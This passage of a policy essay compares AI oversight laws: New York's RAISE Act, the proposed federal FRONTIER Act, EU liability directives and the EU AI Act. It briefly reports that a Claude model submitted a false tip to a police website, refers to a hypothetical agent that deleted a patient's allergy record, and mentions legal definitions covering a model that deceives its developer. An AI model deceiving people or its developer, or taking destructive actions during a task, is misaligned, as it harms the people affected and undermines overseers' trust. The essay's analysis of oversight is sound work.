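The final text, published by the New York State Legislature, drops the ban on dangerous releases. Its rules are close to California's, but it requires faster incident reports and creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services. To operate an advanced model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office can't reject a model as unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company it applies to.

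The attorney general can sue for larger penalties, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. Such a company may also have too little money to pay for a disaster it causes, and it could escape most of the Act's duties.

The state began building the office before the law took effect. The office had made its first full-time hire by September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 10 it opened the registration portal, which large developers must use by January 1 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI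 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office will not publish its first report on incidents until 2028.

### What companies have to tell

Two events in 2026 show how much outsiders still depend on what developers choose to disclose.

In the fall Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. No American statute gave METR a right to more than Anthropic chose to provide.

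The redactions may be justified, since publishing methods for faster progress could make everyone less safe. Showing the full documents to an authority that must keep them secret would avoid that problem. New York's office will receive confidential summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the developers write the summaries. A developer may redact trade secrets from its public documents if it explains the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. The New York law does not expressly entitle the office to read those originals.

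The other event was a false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The New York law would probably not have helped. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It doesn't cover a false tip that nobody acted on. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, so a company that doesn't notice for two months isn't late.

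A broader definition would catch more near misses but overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could test broader reporting without new legislation.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has spent more time on whether states may regulate AI than on regulating it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption, but an executive order can't itself cancel a state statute.

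Since then, members of Congress have offered national rules in exchange for limits on the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could displace all three state laws on advanced AI, including Illinois's, which takes effect in 2027. The draft would also have written the Commerce Department's AI testing center into statute, so that a later administration could not close it on its own.

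On July 23 the two sponsors and others introduced a different bill, H.R. 9925, to set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The published text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes well beyond the state laws in two ways.

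The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would have a right to see unredacted records, and a federal official could overrule excessive redactions in the public version. In a case like METR's, the evaluator would have had a right to see the evidence, and a government official could have read it too.

A cabinet secretary could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The steps would be:

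1. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. If there is time, the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
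4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the secretary had to justify the order again. Courts could not normally review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, although the developer could still raise constitutional claims. Fines would run to $10 million a day. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace the informal pressure the White House put on OpenAI in June with a power that has deadlines and limits.

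In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

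### Europe's two liability directives

The EU has also changed the law on suing over harm caused by products. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will apply to products sold after that date.

The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts are deciding that question case by case. A software maker is therefore liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the victim shows they are likely.

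In the invented hospital case, the patient whose allergy record the agent deleted would benefit from all of this. An American judge who excluded her only expert would probably end her case, while a European judge could order the developer to hand over its test logs and draw conclusions if the developer failed to do so. The hospital would gain nothing, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

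In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive to ease claims that depend on fault, such as a suit against a company for using a biased hiring program. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected job applicant who has suffered no physical or psychological injury must therefore rely on national fault rules and discrimination law.

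### The EU Act against Daubert

*Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026), a paper on forensic AI, comes closest to directly comparing an AI statute with the courtroom tests. Afroze argues that the EU AI Act protects the integrity of evidence in a "structurally more coherent" way than *Daubert*. Under the Act's high-risk rules, the maker of a police facial recognition system must examine its training data for bias, document the design, keep automatic logs and monitor the system after sale. An American judge looks at the system only if a party challenges it in a particular case, often without access to the maker's documentation.

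American rulings support much of this criticism. Courts in Pennsylvania in 2012 and California in 2015 declined to make developers of DNA software reveal their source code, but a New Jersey court in 2021 ordered a developer to reveal it under a protective order. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal court in Virginia treated a facial recognition match as a lead that a detective had confirmed, so it did not subject the software to *Daubert* review. No evidence rule could have required the software's maker to keep logs before a case began.

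Afroze's account of the American side has gaps, however. Afroze writes that the Supreme Court rejected *Frye* as "insufficiently rigorous", but Justice Blackmun objected that a rigid test clashed with the liberal approach of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Afroze also claims that American law has no AI-specific prohibition on police use of the technology, overlooking state limits on facial recognition.

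The larger problem is that the comparison is between a working system with known faults and a European one that has not started. When Afroze wrote in May 2026, the high-risk duties were due within three months, but the EU then postponed them to December 2027. Nobody can yet measure whether the Act keeps bad evidence out of court.

Several features of the Act also weaken the claim. Makers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance, and makers of facial recognition can do so too if they follow official technical standards. The record of hair examiners and bite-mark dentists is a warning against letting people vouch for their own methods. The technical documentation goes to regulators, but the Act gives defendants no general right to see it. Police normally need authorization to search recorded footage for a suspect, but not for an initial search to identify one from facts linked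 to the crime. Detroit police came to suspect Robert Williams through that kind of search. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure.

Afroze proposes that missing documentation should create a presumption against admitting the evidence, which would give the Act force at trial. Courts and legislators would have to adopt that rule, since the Act itself doesn't tell judges what to exclude. A riskier proposal would have American courts presume that a product with a European certificate is reliable. In many cases, a company's assessment of its own product would then shift the burden to the defendant. The two systems would work better together if the statute required the maker to produce the records and the judge let the defendant's expert test them.

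### An FDA for algorithms

Andrew Tutt made the best-known argument for a specialized regulator in the 2017 law journal article *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt thought tort and criminal law would be inadequate for programs that learn from data, because their behavior is hard to explain and their failures are hard to predict. He proposed a new federal agency that would sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use.

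The history of drug regulation gives the proposal much of its appeal. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred Americans, Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. It added a requirement for proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects around the world. Liability suits were already possible before both laws. A drug agency can demand studies that no plaintiff could afford, and its scientists see every company's results, while a judge sees only the evidence in one case.

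But a drug trial tests a stated use in a defined group of patients, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Later versions of the idea mostly drop the requirement to prove a model works and concentrate on severe dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that an agency should license models above a certain capability level. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers closely resemble these private regulators.

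### Four objections and the record so far

The first drafts of AI laws have often defined the wrong thing. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 identified developers partly by what they spent on computing, a test legislators had already agreed to replace with the $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in employment, lending and similar decisions in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws up to June 2026, found that governments agree on the broad outline but disagree on key definitions and scope.

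These are real failures, though legislators corrected them before the faulty rules bound anyone. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, draws the lesson that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to publish test results needs fewer definitions than a duty to pass a particular test.

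A rule can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. In 1958 Congress barred food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose. Laboratories later learned to detect traces far too small to matter, but the rule still covered some pesticide residues until Congress exempted them in 1996.

The AI statutes provide for their own revision. The Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of parliament, and it must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions annually from 2027, and New York's office must include suggested amendments in its yearly reports. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, find similar mechanisms in several AI frameworks but point out that none specifies what information should trigger a change.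 They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But without specified triggers, revision depends on whether officials are paying attention and whom they listen to.

Large companies are likely to have some influence over AI regulation. Industry pressure helped remove New York's ban on dangerous releases, and developers will pay for the office that oversees them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for the companies they judge, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be strict. It does bar conflicts of interest and would have Congress's auditors report each year on the verifiers' independence, but a verifier chosen by the government would have less reason to please the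 developer. The revenue threshold addresses a different concern, that large companies would use regulation to crush small rivals, by putting most of the burden on the large companies.

The evidence is most mixed on the objection that statutes take too long. The EU's high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, if the date holds. That is longer than the federal evidence committee expects to need for its rule on AI output. But SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, and the RAISE Act will have taken 22 months. A licensing agency could also delay useful models while it studied them, so the FRONTIER Act's expiring orders suit fast-changing products better than approval in advance.

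Kolt and colleagues think waiting is risky, because by the time people understand what a fast-spreading technology can do, it may be too late to act effectively. The case for strong intervention can therefore be stronger early on, when less is known. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread. Closing a border unnecessarily is also expensive, so the comparison is more persuasive for testing and reporting duties than for a ban. These duties cost developers relatively little and produce the information officials would need to decide whether to go further.
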